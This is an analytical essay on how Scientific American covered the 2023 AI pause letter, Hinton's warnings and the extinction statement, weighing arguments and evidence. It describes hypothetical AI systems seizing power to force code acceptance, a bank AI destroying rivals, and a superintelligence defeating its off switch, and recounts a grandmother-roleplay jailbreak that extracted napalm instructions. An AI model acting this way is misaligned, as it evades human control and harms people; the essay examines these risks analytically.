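# Scientific American on the 2023 AI pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and the extinction statement

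## The magazine, the three events and the terms of the debate

*Scientific American* is an American magazine that explains science and technology to general readers. In 2023 its editors, its reporters and several outside authors wrote about whether artificial intelligence (AI) might endanger humanity. Three events had put that question in the news. In the pause letter, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) covered the letter on 29 March. In April Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped to develop the methods behind current AI, resigned from Google and began to warn publicly about the technology. On 30 May another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, announced the extinction statement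 in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

*Scientific American*, founded in 1845, is the oldest continuously published magazine in the United States. By its own account, it reaches more than 20 million people a month in print, online and by email, and it publishes work by scientists, scholars and policy makers as well as journalists. Springer Nature, which publishes the research journal *Nature*, owned it throughout 2023 and 2025. In June 2026 the company announced the magazine's sale to LabX Media Group, a science media firm, in *Springer Nature to divest its consumer media businesses* (2026). Jeanna Bryner, the new editor in chief, promised in *SciAm is on the move* (2026) that scientists would continue to describe their own work to its readers. Because the magazine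 publishes so much work by outsiders, a quotation "from *Scientific American*" may express a contributor's view rather than the magazine's.

### Who speaks in each kind of piece

Staff podcasts are the most personal. Sophie Bushwick, then the technology editor, discussed the news in short episodes of *Science, Quickly* with Kelso Harper in April 2023 (*What You Need to Know about GPT‑4*), Tulika Bose in May (*Why We're Worried about Generative AI*), and the contributing editor George Musser that summer (*Should We Care About AI's Emergent Abilities?*). The hosts explain, joke and give opinions. Bushwick used the words "for me" to give her own view when she told Bose which dangers worried her most.

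*AI Is Getting Powerful. But Can Researchers Make It Principled?* is a reported article in which Mordechai Rorvig interviews people who disagree and mostly keeps personal opinion out. It came out on 4 April 2023, according to the magazine's author page for Rorvig, and does not mention the pause letter, which had been in the news for six days. Rorvig was a freelancer, and a grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds research on catastrophic risks from AI, supported this journalism. The grant is relevant to judging the attention the article gives to such risks, though Rorvig also gave the sceptics plenty of room.

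The magazine's opinion essays come from outside authors arguing for their own views. In *Here's Why AI May Be Extremely Dangerous* (May 2023), Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar of philosophy and neuroscience who had signed the pause letter, argued for a halt. In an August 2023 essay, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna instead wanted policy based on research into the harms AI was already doing. Both essays carry a notice that the views are "not necessarily those of Scientific American", and they conflict, so they cannot both represent the magazine's position. The magazine returned to the subject in 2025 with *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, by Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute.

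A reprint is one step further removed from the magazine's editors. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits wrote *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think* for *The Conversation*, a website where academics write for the public, and *Scientific American* republished it on 12 July 2023. The magazine credits the source at the top of the article and lists the piece under "Opinion" on Eisikovits's author page. But the article lacks the notice on Hunt's essay, so a reader arriving from a search engine could easily mistake it for the magazine's own judgement.

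The magazine's policy page, *Standards and Ethics*, commits the editors to labeling opinions clearly and fact-checking all original and translated work. The page was last updated in April 2026, and the 2023 wording may have differed. For most pieces, the checkers review names, quotations, broad statistics and basic study findings. This can catch a wrong percentage in an essay on superintelligence, but it can't establish whether the essay's forecast is sound.

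The editors did speak for the magazine in *Safeguarding AI Is Up to Everyone*, which Bushwick's newsletter of 5 September 2023 introduced as an editorial. They wrote "we recommend" and called for regulation. They wanted all US agencies to agree quickly on common safety rules and each agency to add its own for the industries it oversees, because chatbots, drug-discovery programs and self-driving cars can cause different kinds of harm. Their complaints were practical. Companies did not have to disclose their training data, and artists and writers were suing some companies for using their work without payment. Even developers could not explain how their products reached decisions, rejected loan applicants had nobody to appeal to, and it was unclear who was responsible for a libellous fake.

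The editors gave the pause letter one sentence. They mentioned that "a bunch of technologists" wanted a moratorium and recalled that biologists had paused gene-transfer experiments in the 1970s, but neither backed nor opposed the idea. They also misstated the threshold as products "more powerful than ChatGPT". The letter specified GPT-4, whereas ChatGPT is a chatbot that had launched on an older, weaker model. They described Hinton as scared and left out the extinction statement, which was by then three months old. The magazine had endorsed a presidential candidate in 2020, so a general reluctance to take sides can't explain why they stayed neutral. The closest the magazine came to an official position was on harm already under way and rules to limit it, and it took no view on extinction.

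In December 2022 the staff asked ChatGPT to write a *Scientific American* editorial. They published the result in *ChatGPT Explains Why AIs like ChatGPT Should Be Regulated* to demonstrate what the program could do, not as an actual editorial.

Neither the magazine's list of Bushwick's 2023 pieces nor its AI listing for that spring includes a news report on the pause letter or the extinction statement, but the lists may be incomplete.

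| Date | Author | Kind | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Shermer | Column by an outside author | None (earlier background) |
| March 2023 | Bushwick | Staff article | Release of GPT-4 |
| 4 April 2023 | Rorvig | Reported article | None mentioned |
| April 2023 | Harper and Bushwick | Staff podcast | Pause letter |
| May 2023 | Bose and Bushwick | Staff podcast | Hinton's departure |
| May 2023 | Hunt | Opinion essay | Hinton's departure, pause letter |
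| Summer 2023 | Bushwick and Musser | Staff podcast | None (how the models work) |
| 12 July 2023 | Eisikovits | Reprinted opinion essay | Extinction statement |
| August 2023 | Bender and Hanna | Opinion essay | Extinction statement |
| By 5 September 2023 | The editors | Editorial | Pause letter, Hinton's warnings |
| 2025 | Vermeer | Opinion essay | The extinction question |

The table's two earliest entries, Michael Shermer's column and Bushwick's article on GPT-4, came before the letter and get a fuller account below.

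### The vocabulary

A *large language model* is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write and converse. Bushwick told Harper that researchers build a neural network, a program with a structure loosely inspired by the brain, and feed it text until it learns which words generally follow others. People then test it and adjust it, she explained, to make its answers coherent. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are large language models, and ChatGPT is the interface through which the public uses them.

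*Emergent abilities* are skills a model shows without having been explicitly trained for them. Bushwick gave translation and arithmetic as examples and said such skills appear once a model is big enough and has trained on enough text, for reasons researchers do not fully understand. This matters for safety because, if skills can appear without warning, a developer cannot list in advance everything the next model will be able to do.

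*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person, and *superintelligence* means AI that surpasses people across a broad range of tasks. Neither existed in 2023. Much of the argument was about whether language models could lead to AGI, and how quickly superintelligence would follow.

*Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend it to. Rorvig illustrated it with a scenario from researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Engineers build an AI that writes code and give it the goal of getting human programmers to accept its submissions. Acceptances and rejections teach it to write better code, as the engineers wanted. But because the goal they set was acceptance, a sufficiently capable system might find that the surest way to achieve it is to seize enough power to force the programmers to accept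 its code. The system could do this without malice, because its goal differs slightly from what the engineers intended, and the gap grows as the system becomes more capable.

Writers used "alignment" loosely. Bushwick's March 2023 article defined "aligned" as designed to follow human ethics, which is a narrower idea. Rorvig reported that some companies also counted racially biased or deceptive output as a failure of alignment, and hoped that fixing it would teach them something about future systems. Hunt treated the alignment problem and the "control problem" as the same, although people might manage to restrain a system whose goals are wrong and would hardly need to restrain one whose goals are right.

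*Present harms* are damage AI already does, such as wrongful arrests, biased decisions, fraud and false information. Rorvig's cases included software that unfairly advises against parole and social media feeds that steer toxic content to vulnerable teenagers. In the gravest case, Amnesty International alleged that Meta's algorithms had amplified incitement against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. These harms are more concrete than extinction, but some are also disputed. Other researchers challenged the 2016 investigation that found racial bias in parole software, and the Berkeley researcher Jonathan Stray told Rorvig that without data from the platforms it was "hard to know what the actual bad effects are".

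Rorvig's interviews also show the central disagreement in its simplest form. "I think we have much worse problems going on today," said Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, called preventing a catastrophe from a powerful future system "the primary problem we need to solve", and admitted that nobody knew how to align systems much smarter than people. Both could be right about the facts, but they disagreed about where scarce attention should go, which depends on how likely and how near such a catastrophe is.

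### Before the letter

The magazine had already published a confident answer to that question in its March 2017 issue. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, wrote the column *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, which appeared in that issue as "Apocalypse AI". He was replying to warnings from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper-clip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paper clips and ends up turning every available atom, including those in human bodies, into paper clips.

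Shermer's main argument was that every such story depends on a long series of ifs, and that there is no apocalypse if any one of them fails. He borrowed the list from Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering. People would have to build AI equal to a human. The AI would have to fully understand how it works, then improve itself into a superintelligence and begin, by accident or malice, to consume resources. And people would have to fail to pull the plug. Winfield concluded that the risk was "not impossible" but "improbable".

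The logic is correct as far as it goes, but the conclusion needs numbers that neither man supplied. The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its links, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones have held:

P(disaster) = P(C₁) × P(C₂ | C₁) × … × P(C₅ | C₁, …, C₄)

If each of the five links has a 50 per cent chance, multiplying the chances gives about 3 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, the result is about 59 per cent. The links also affect one another. A system that had made itself superintelligent would presumably be harder to switch off, so the last link becomes more likely once the others are in place. The chain also describes only one route to disaster. A person who deliberately used a much weaker system to do great harm would need none of Winfield's middle steps.

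Shermer's other arguments were weaker or more likely to date. He thought that saying computers would "want" things implied they had emotions, but a chess program pursues checkmate without feeling anything, and the paper-clip story requires no more than that. Following the psychologist Steven Pinker, he said that doom scenarios project an aggressive male psychology onto machines. This is a fair reply to stories about robots that lust for power, but the paper-clip machine takes atoms because they are useful to it. He also cited the "zero percent historical success rate" of apocalyptic predictions, but for predictions of human extinction the rate must be zero as long as anyone is alive to measure it.

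The column's argument rests on there being enough time to respond. Shermer wrote that AI had developed more slowly than its promoters predicted, so people could add checks at each stage, and he quoted Google's Eric Schmidt asking whether humans wouldn't notice trouble and turn the computers off. He concluded that "we have plenty of time" to build fail-safes, which, like the "Yet" in the headline, concedes that AI could become a threat later. A sudden jump in what AI could do would count against his argument.

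Six years later, *What the New GPT-4 AI Can Do*, Bushwick's staff article on the model's release in March 2023, described something like a jump. GPT-4 could take in images as well as text, and in OpenAI's demonstration it turned a hand-drawn sketch of a simple website into working code. According to the company, it reached human-level scores on many exams designed for people, including a simulated bar exam, though it did poorly in English literature, and it could handle more than 25,000 words at once. Jonathan May, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, asked it for a phrase describing his field whose initials would spell CUTE LAB NAME. GPT-4 managed this with one letter too many, where the older GPT-3.5 had failed. When asked for a Petrarchan sonnet, it wrote a Shakespearean one.

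Bushwick gave the model's flaws about as much space as its feats. It still made things up and showed bias, and determined users could still get around the limits on what it would say. May explained that its answers could not be trusted outright because it has no database to look things up in and produces text a word at a time, choosing what is most plausible given its training. When he asked it about GPT-4, it replied that there was no such thing. Bushwick's statement that the program "can learn from everything that unofficial testers enter into the system" could mislead, because a model of this kind does not retrain itself as people chat with it. Its developer may use the conversations in a later round of training.

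Several of the dangers in the article involve people misusing the tool, who might get bomb-making instructions, run a harassment campaign or sway an election with false information. Bushwick also warned that a chatbot that writes like a person can lead people to think it reasons like one, and they may then believe its wrong answers. She reported that OpenAI had withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing competition and safety, which made it hard for outsiders to judge its abilities or risks. Nobody she quoted raised the possibility of machines escaping human control. The scientist and author Gary Marcus compared such systems to bulls in a china shop, powerful but reckless, and advised waiting two months to see how people felt once the shock had worn off, but the pause letter was in the news before the end of March.

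## April 2023: explaining the letter that asked for a pause

### What the signatories wanted

The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI launched GPT-4, but it reached the news only a week later. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a halt in training that would begin immediately and last at least six months. The halt had to include all the main developers, and outsiders had to be able to verify it. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

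The signatories' main reason was that laboratories were racing to build ever more powerful systems that nobody, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They said these systems were becoming competitive with people at general tasks. They asked whether society should let machines flood it with propaganda and automate away all the jobs, and whether it should build nonhuman minds that might one day replace people, and risk losing control of civilisation. They did not want "unelected tech leaders" to make these decisions. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and the signatories replied, "That point is now."

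During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, overseen by outside auditors, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Lawmakers were to set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power, make developers liable for harm and pay for safety research. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which the Future of Life Institute posted on 31 March, acknowledged that the work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The institute mainly hoped that competing companies would use the time to coordinate. It also suggested defining "more powerful than GPT-4", which the letter had left undefined, by the total computation used to train a model.

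The letter asked for a pause of "at least" six months. If training could resume only once systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt, and if, as Jan Leike told Rorvig that same spring, nobody knew how to align systems much smarter than people, the pause might have lasted for years.

By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak got most of the attention, but the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had more to do with the text, because the institute's staff consulted them while writing it. Gary Marcus signed soon after advising Bushwick's readers to wait two months and see. Alan Winfield, whose series of ifs Shermer had used in 2017 to argue there was plenty of time, also signed.

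### What listeners heard

Harper and Bushwick began their April podcast with the letter. Bushwick said GPT-4 was so good that some AI researchers were "asking everyone to press pause". In a clip, a newscaster named Musk and Wozniak and summarized the letter's thesis that powerful systems should wait until people know their effects will be positive and their risks manageable. The newscaster called it a pause "on AI development", and Bushwick later used the same words. The signatories wanted to stop only the training of the largest models and had expressly ruled out a pause on AI development in general.

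The hosts then turned to GPT-4's exam results. It had taken the SAT, graduate admission tests and some sommelier exams, and it scored "in the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam", the test American lawyers must pass. The figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which lists a score of 298 out of 400, or about the 90th percentile, compared with about the 10th for GPT-3.5.

The percentile has not held up well. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that OpenAI had given no source for it. The likeliest basis was a conversion chart from a February sitting of the Illinois exam. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, so almost any decent score looks good beside theirs. Martínez compared the same 298 points with other groups:

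| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sitting in July | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| People sitting for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

The last row gives a range because Martínez's text and table disagree. These figures are also estimates, since the July row uses Illinois data and the other two assume that scores follow a bell curve. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but doubted the grading of the essays, so the true standing may be even lower. GPT-4 was far better than its predecessor and would have passed, but its essays were worse than those of most people who become lawyers. Bushwick reported the number accurately and told listeners that OpenAI's own team had set the exams, and the correction came a year later.

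Bushwick then turned to the technology's flaws. She said that GPT had generated a false claim that a law professor had sexually harassed a student, citing a news article that did not exist. She also said that a man in Australia was planning to sue over a false claim by ChatGPT that he had gone to prison for bribery. She gave no names or sources for either case.

Harper asked what anyone could do about such problems, and Bushwick answered with the letter. This was an odd answer, because a halt to training bigger models would have left ChatGPT running and would not have stopped it from libelling people. Bushwick gave the letter one sentence before turning to its critics, AI ethicists who had "pointed out that those claims actually hype up the technology". But she had mentioned only the letter's request and none of its claims. Apart from the newscaster's line at the start, listeners heard nothing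 about the race between laboratories, the fear of losing control, the safety rules or the government moratorium. "Pointed out" also treats a disputed charge as a fact.

Bushwick did not name the ethicists. The best-known reply came from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models is known as "Stochastic Parrots". The institute had listed that paper first among its references, and the four objected to how it used their work. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*, published by the research institute DAIR, they called the harms of AI "real and present" and blamed the people and companies that deploy it. Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* that they agreed with some of the recommendations, such as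 watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that it was unclear what would count as more powerful than GPT-4.

The charge of hype has some merit. The institute cited two works to support the claim that AI was becoming competitive with people, and one was OpenAI's own report, which included an inflated bar exam percentile. But a claim that flatters a company can still be true, and the institute's staff replied that AGI might well be possible sooner than many expected. They also denied ignoring present harms and listed several, including discrimination and misinformation. Bushwick told listeners that other researchers wanted transparency about training data and guardrails before release. The signatories had also asked for more transparent systems, so the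 two groups agreed more than she suggested.

Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* was openly on the critics' side, and much of it concerned the longtermist philosophy of some of the letter's backers, who give great weight to the welfare of future generations. Yet it quoted most of the letter's sentence about the out-of-control race, so its readers learned more of the signatories' reasoning than listeners did from Bushwick's neutral account.

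Her episode also left out people who opposed a pause because they wanted well-meaning developers to keep building AI. In *Stop the AI Pause*, Orrell, Thierer and Meserole noted that the Soviet Union had ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced to develop them. They argued that well-meaning developers would need advanced AI to block hostile ones. The institute replied that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. That reply holds only if the pause ends on time, which the institute's own safety standard made doubtful.

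Harper then raised AGI. Bushwick mentioned a paper by "one researcher" who saw "glimmers" of it in GPT-4, and said the paper had drawn a lot of criticism. This was almost certainly *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by Sébastien Bubeck and several colleagues, the other work the institute cited on AI's competitiveness with people. Listeners could not have known that she was dismissing part of the letter's evidence. She herself did not expect a model of this kind to become AGI, and said there was "no mind behind it, just the illusion of one".

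AGI is a matter of what a system can do, so the lack of a mind does not settle the question. A program with no inner life might do most intellectual work as well as a person. Bushwick next discussed emergent abilities, which should have made her less sure about the limits of such models. The magazine's later staff writing is more cautious. Béchard suggested in *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* that people keep moving the targets for AGI and may hardly recognise it when it arrives.

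Bushwick was strongest on trust, a worry she had already raised in her March article. She and Harper recalled that people once followed GPS directions into lakes, and people might defer to a chatbot on weightier matters. She cited a study in which statements from ChatGPT swayed people's moral judgements even though they believed they were unaffected. A voter might rely on a chatbot's invented facts in the same way, and, as she said, that problem would not require AGI.

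### The dispute behind the letter

Rorvig's article of 4 April never mentions the letter, but it gave *Scientific American* readers a better explanation of the reasons behind it. DeepMind's hypothetical example of an AI that writes code shows what losing control of a system might mean. The article also covers the disagreement between Leike and Cynthia Rudin over priorities, which Bushwick reduced to a sentence about hype.

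Rorvig also explained value alignment, a proposed remedy that Stuart Russell pioneered. Researchers look for ways to train an AI system to learn human values and act on them, and they could develop the method now so that it is ready before dangerous systems exist. Oren Etzioni, of the Allen Institute for AI, thought this too narrow. "The issue is not that AI's got the wrong values," he said, since people's choices also depend on their knowledge, and an AI with false beliefs will choose badly whatever it values. His objection fits a chatbot that invents a harassment case, but not the DeepMind scenario, where the system's goal is wrong and better knowledge would only make it more effective at pursuing that goal.

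Russell had helped with the letter a few weeks before, and three DeepMind research scientists are listed as signatories. Rorvig mentioned neither fact, perhaps because he finished the article before the news broke. Despite the Open Philanthropy grant named on his *Scientific American* author page, he called the catastrophic hazards "so far entirely conjectural" and spent the first half of the article on harms already happening.

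### Why people signed

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked signatories about the letter for a course paper, *Why They're Worried*. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find and to nearly all the early ones from MIT. They received 37 contributions, some through online forms, and spoke with 21 people.

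Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not envisage an apocalypse. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. The signatories thought AI was moving too fast and wanted to say so publicly. Some hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, since no company could safely do so alone. Others were addressing regulators or the public. Winfield said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but "Regulators will". He called the rush to release systems that nobody understands "just bad engineering".

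They worried mostly about near-term harms: misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, people growing attached to chatbots, and power concentrating in a few companies. A few feared extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1 per cent chance of it was reason enough not to build systems more powerful than GPT-4.

The sample is small, and Struckman and Kupiec acknowledged its bias. About a quarter of the people they approached responded, and MIT is heavily represented. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, when it was already clear that no laboratory was stopping, so the signatories may have remembered their hopes as more modest than they were. Even so, the findings make it hard to argue that the signatories were united by a belief in doom.

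The magazine's April coverage included little of this. Neither Rorvig nor the podcast's hosts quoted anyone on why they had signed, and Bushwick contrasted the signatories with researchers who cared about current problems, although many signatories cared most about those problems. Oddly, her awkward description of the letter as a response to chatbots that make things up was closer to Vardi's "clear and present danger" than the letter's own talk of nonhuman minds was. The magazine's readers did not get a signatory's full argument for stopping until Tamlyn Hunt's essay in May.

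### After the six months

The pause never happened. By November 2025 an OpenAI model could keep up a complex task for about two hours and 42 minutes before failing, where GPT-4 had managed a few minutes on the same test, as Deni Ellis Béchard reported in Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*

On 22 October 2025 the institute tried again with a shorter statement that demanded more. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, lists Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. The institute's website now dates the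 announcement to March 2026. More than 50,000 other people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

A signatory writing in Asia Times called the new demand a global ban, unlike the temporary pause of 2023. Russell insisted that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. In practice the difference may be slight, because a requirement that nobody can yet meet stops the work just as a ban would. The new demand improved on the old one by replacing an arbitrary six months with conditions, but it was even harder to enforce. A regulator could compare a planned training run with GPT-4's, but nobody can say in advance which run will produce superintelligence.

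The institute also published a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the unregulated status quo. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, since the others may be undecided or want different rules.

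The campaign has continued. In September 2026, the Future of Life Institute's director welcomed calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Two months later, the institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), which opposes AI that can build itself.

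*Scientific American* does not appear to have covered the 2025 call. The institute's newsletter listed the outlets that did as the Associated Press, the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* "and more". The omission is most telling in Béchard's article, which he wrote soon afterwards about whether superintelligence is near. He quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on how soon it might arrive and mentioned the safety tests that companies run, but he did not mention the tens of thousands of people who had just asked those companies to stop.

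## May 2023: Hinton's warnings in a podcast and an opinion essay

### Hinton's change of mind

Geoffrey Hinton's research on neural networks laid much of the groundwork for chatbots such as ChatGPT. In 2019 he shared the Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and he spent ten years overseeing Google's research team in Toronto. He resigned at 75 because he wanted to discuss the safety of AI without worrying about Google's business. "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that," he said, in an interview quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?*

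Hinton thought that the *New York Times*, which interviewed him on 1 May, had implied that he had left Google to criticise it. He corrected this on Twitter the same day, writing that he had left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google" and that the company "has acted very responsibly". DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported the correction.

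Hinton had once thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or further. Fortune (2023) reported that he had "suddenly switched" his views and now thought the models were very close to human intelligence. He suspected that what goes on inside them might be better than what goes on in a brain. The other two winners of the award disagreed about the danger. Bengio had signed the pause letter, while LeCun, at Meta, was more optimistic.

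### Extinction as the last of four consequences

Bose and Bushwick discussed Hinton's warnings at the end of their May podcast, after three dangers that Bushwick considered more immediate. The episode came out the week OpenAI's Sam Altman testified to Congress, and a week after Google announced AI features for email, word processing and search. Bushwick blamed competition for the rush to release AI products. Google had developed some of the principles behind GPT-4 but kept its own models private until ChatGPT's success forced it to respond.

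The first consequence was false and harmful text. Bushwick said that a chatbot asked for the population of Mars might answer three million, in a tone that people tend to trust. She expected newer models to make things up less often but never to stop. Users also kept finding ways around the guardrails meant to block dangerous requests. One user told a chatbot to pretend to be a grandmother who used to tell bedtime stories about her work in a napalm factory, and the story it told included instructions for making napalm.

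The second was lost jobs. AI makes people more productive, but Bushwick expected employers to keep the gains and dismiss some staff. She thought entry-level programmers and the writers of routine sports and market reports were especially at risk. In her view, some companies would settle for a mediocre imitation of a good journalist if it was cheap enough. She was right about programming work itself. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), though that figure doesn't show whether programmers lost their jobs. Meta then let outside researchers study its model LLaMA, but Bushwick also feared that the few companies rich enough to train large models would stop allowing such access.

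Bushwick acknowledged that the third consequence concerned *Scientific American* itself. Much of the magazine's web traffic comes from Google searches. If Google answers a question with a summary of the magazine's reporting, few people will click through, and publications that depend on advertising will lose money. In her worst case, the publications that survive fill the web with cheap AI text, which Google's AI then summarises.

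She then turned to what she called the "science fiction doomsday scenario", in which AI destroys humanity. Bose mentioned HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In a recorded clip, Hinton said it was quite conceivable that humanity was "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". He argued that digital intelligence needs too much energy and careful construction to have evolved by itself, so biological intelligence had to come first and build it. Digital intelligence could then absorb everything people have written, and later learn much faster from direct experience of the world. He said the machines might keep people for a while to run the power stations, "but after that maybe not".

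In the clip, Hinton explains how machines might overtake people but not why they would get rid of them. Bushwick suggested a reason, using the example of an AI told to maximise the money a bank makes. The AI might work out that the best way is to destroy all the other banks, since customers would then have nowhere else to go. It needn't be sentient or hostile to reach that conclusion. The DeepMind code-writing AI in Rorvig's article goes wrong in the same way. Bushwick added that the system would need "enough initiative" and would have to lack guardrails.

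Bose asked how likely this was, but Bushwick gave no estimate. She refused to "just dismiss this idea as catastrophizing", because Hinton was an expert, but she worried more about people using AI against other people. Propaganda, scams and the loss of stable careers seemed more immediate to her. Immediacy is a sensible basis for deciding what to tackle first, but a weaker one for deciding what matters most, since a remote danger may need years of preparation.

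She partly answered this by saying that caution before release, limits on use and human oversight would help against both kinds of danger. Oversight does help with both, but a rule that stops a chatbot from writing scam emails won't give the banking system a better goal.

Hinton's views were also closer to Bushwick's than listeners could have guessed, because the podcast presented him only as someone who feared the end of humanity. He had told the *New York Times* that it was hard to see how to keep "bad actors" from using AI for bad things, and that people might soon "not be able to know what is true anymore", according to DW. In October 2023, months after he topped the list of signatories to the extinction statement, his biggest immediate worry was unemployment, Fortune (2023) reported.

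### Whether the models only parrot

Bushwick gave one piece of scientific evidence for taking the fourth consequence seriously. She said researchers suspected that language models were building an internal model of the physical world. The podcast didn't explain why they suspected this, but George Musser did in Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It*. His clearest example was an experiment with Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's black and white pieces.

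Kenneth Li, a doctoral student at Harvard, and his colleagues trained a small copy of the GPT network on millions of Othello games, given only as lists of moves in text. The network learned to continue the lists almost without error. In principle, it could have done this by learning which moves tend to follow which, so the researchers trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to examine the original network layer by layer. With it, they found activity that matched the position of the pieces on the board, though in a convoluted form.

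This was not yet proof, because a network may contain information that it never uses. The researchers then ran the probe in reverse, altering the network's internal activity as if, for instance, a black piece had turned white. The network changed its moves to suit the altered board, which showed that it was using its representation of the board to choose them. Li thought it had learned to do so because working out the rules is the most compact way to account for a huge number of game records.

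Musser wrote that the network became "a nearly perfect player". This overstates the result, because Li's team measured whether its moves were legal, not whether they won games. Discussing the experiment with Bushwick that summer, Musser said more accurately that the network was "playing according to the rules". He was less careful in saying that such systems have about as many neurons as a mammal's brain. The large numbers that companies publish are counts of a network's connections, and it has far fewer neurons.

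Other researchers found something similar in language. Belinda Li and colleagues at MIT gave networks sentences from a text adventure, such as one placing a key in a chest and another in which "you" take it. Inside the networks, they found a record of who or what had the key, and this record changed with each sentence. The philosopher Raphaël Millière typed in a program for calculating the 83rd Fibonacci number, and GPT worked through it correctly. When he asked only for the number, GPT got it wrong, so it had probably not memorised the answer.

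These results count against Bushwick's remark in April that there was only "the illusion" of a mind behind the text, at least if having a mind includes keeping track of the state of things. They also make Hinton's claim that the systems understand more than their training would suggest more plausible. But a list of Othello moves determines the exact position on a 64-square board, while no amount of text determines the exact state of the world. Musser also reported that a slight change of wording could leave a model unable to solve a problem it had just solved. The experiments concern what the models know, while Hinton's fear also depends on what future systems will pursue.

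Musser took a middle position in the podcast. He thought some kind of AGI was "definitely in the foreseeable future", and one researcher had told him to expect something like it within five years, perhaps at the level of a dog or a rat. Language models still lacked a stable identity and could not keep learning. He compared the researchers to a dog about to catch a fire hydrant, thrilled and suddenly worried. Some of them wanted a pause, but Musser, like Bushwick, thought bias, misinformation and the basic question of how the models worked were more pressing than "the Skynet scenarios".

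### From self-improvement to an enforced halt

Tamlyn Hunt thought there was much less time. In Hunt's *Scientific American* essay the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models are improving so fast that they will soon lead to AGI.
2. An AGI will be able to improve itself without human help, and will become superintelligent.
3. People won't be able to control a superintelligence, because it will foresee every defence, including the off switch.
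4. None of this requires the AI to be conscious.
5. Training the most powerful models takes huge server farms and a great deal of energy, so authorities can shut it down.

Hunt concluded that work on anything more powerful than GPT-4 must stop, and that governments could enforce this "with force if required". The pause letter had asked governments for a moratorium but had not mentioned force.

Some details of the evidence for the first premise are shaky. Hunt wrote that 36 per cent of AI experts in a 2023 survey feared a "nuclear-level catastrophe". The number comes from the NLP Community Metasurvey, a 2022 poll of language-processing researchers that Stanford University's AI Index publicised the following spring. Thirty-six per cent of respondents agreed it was plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. People can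 find a disaster plausible without expecting it, and the poll was taken before ChatGPT was released.

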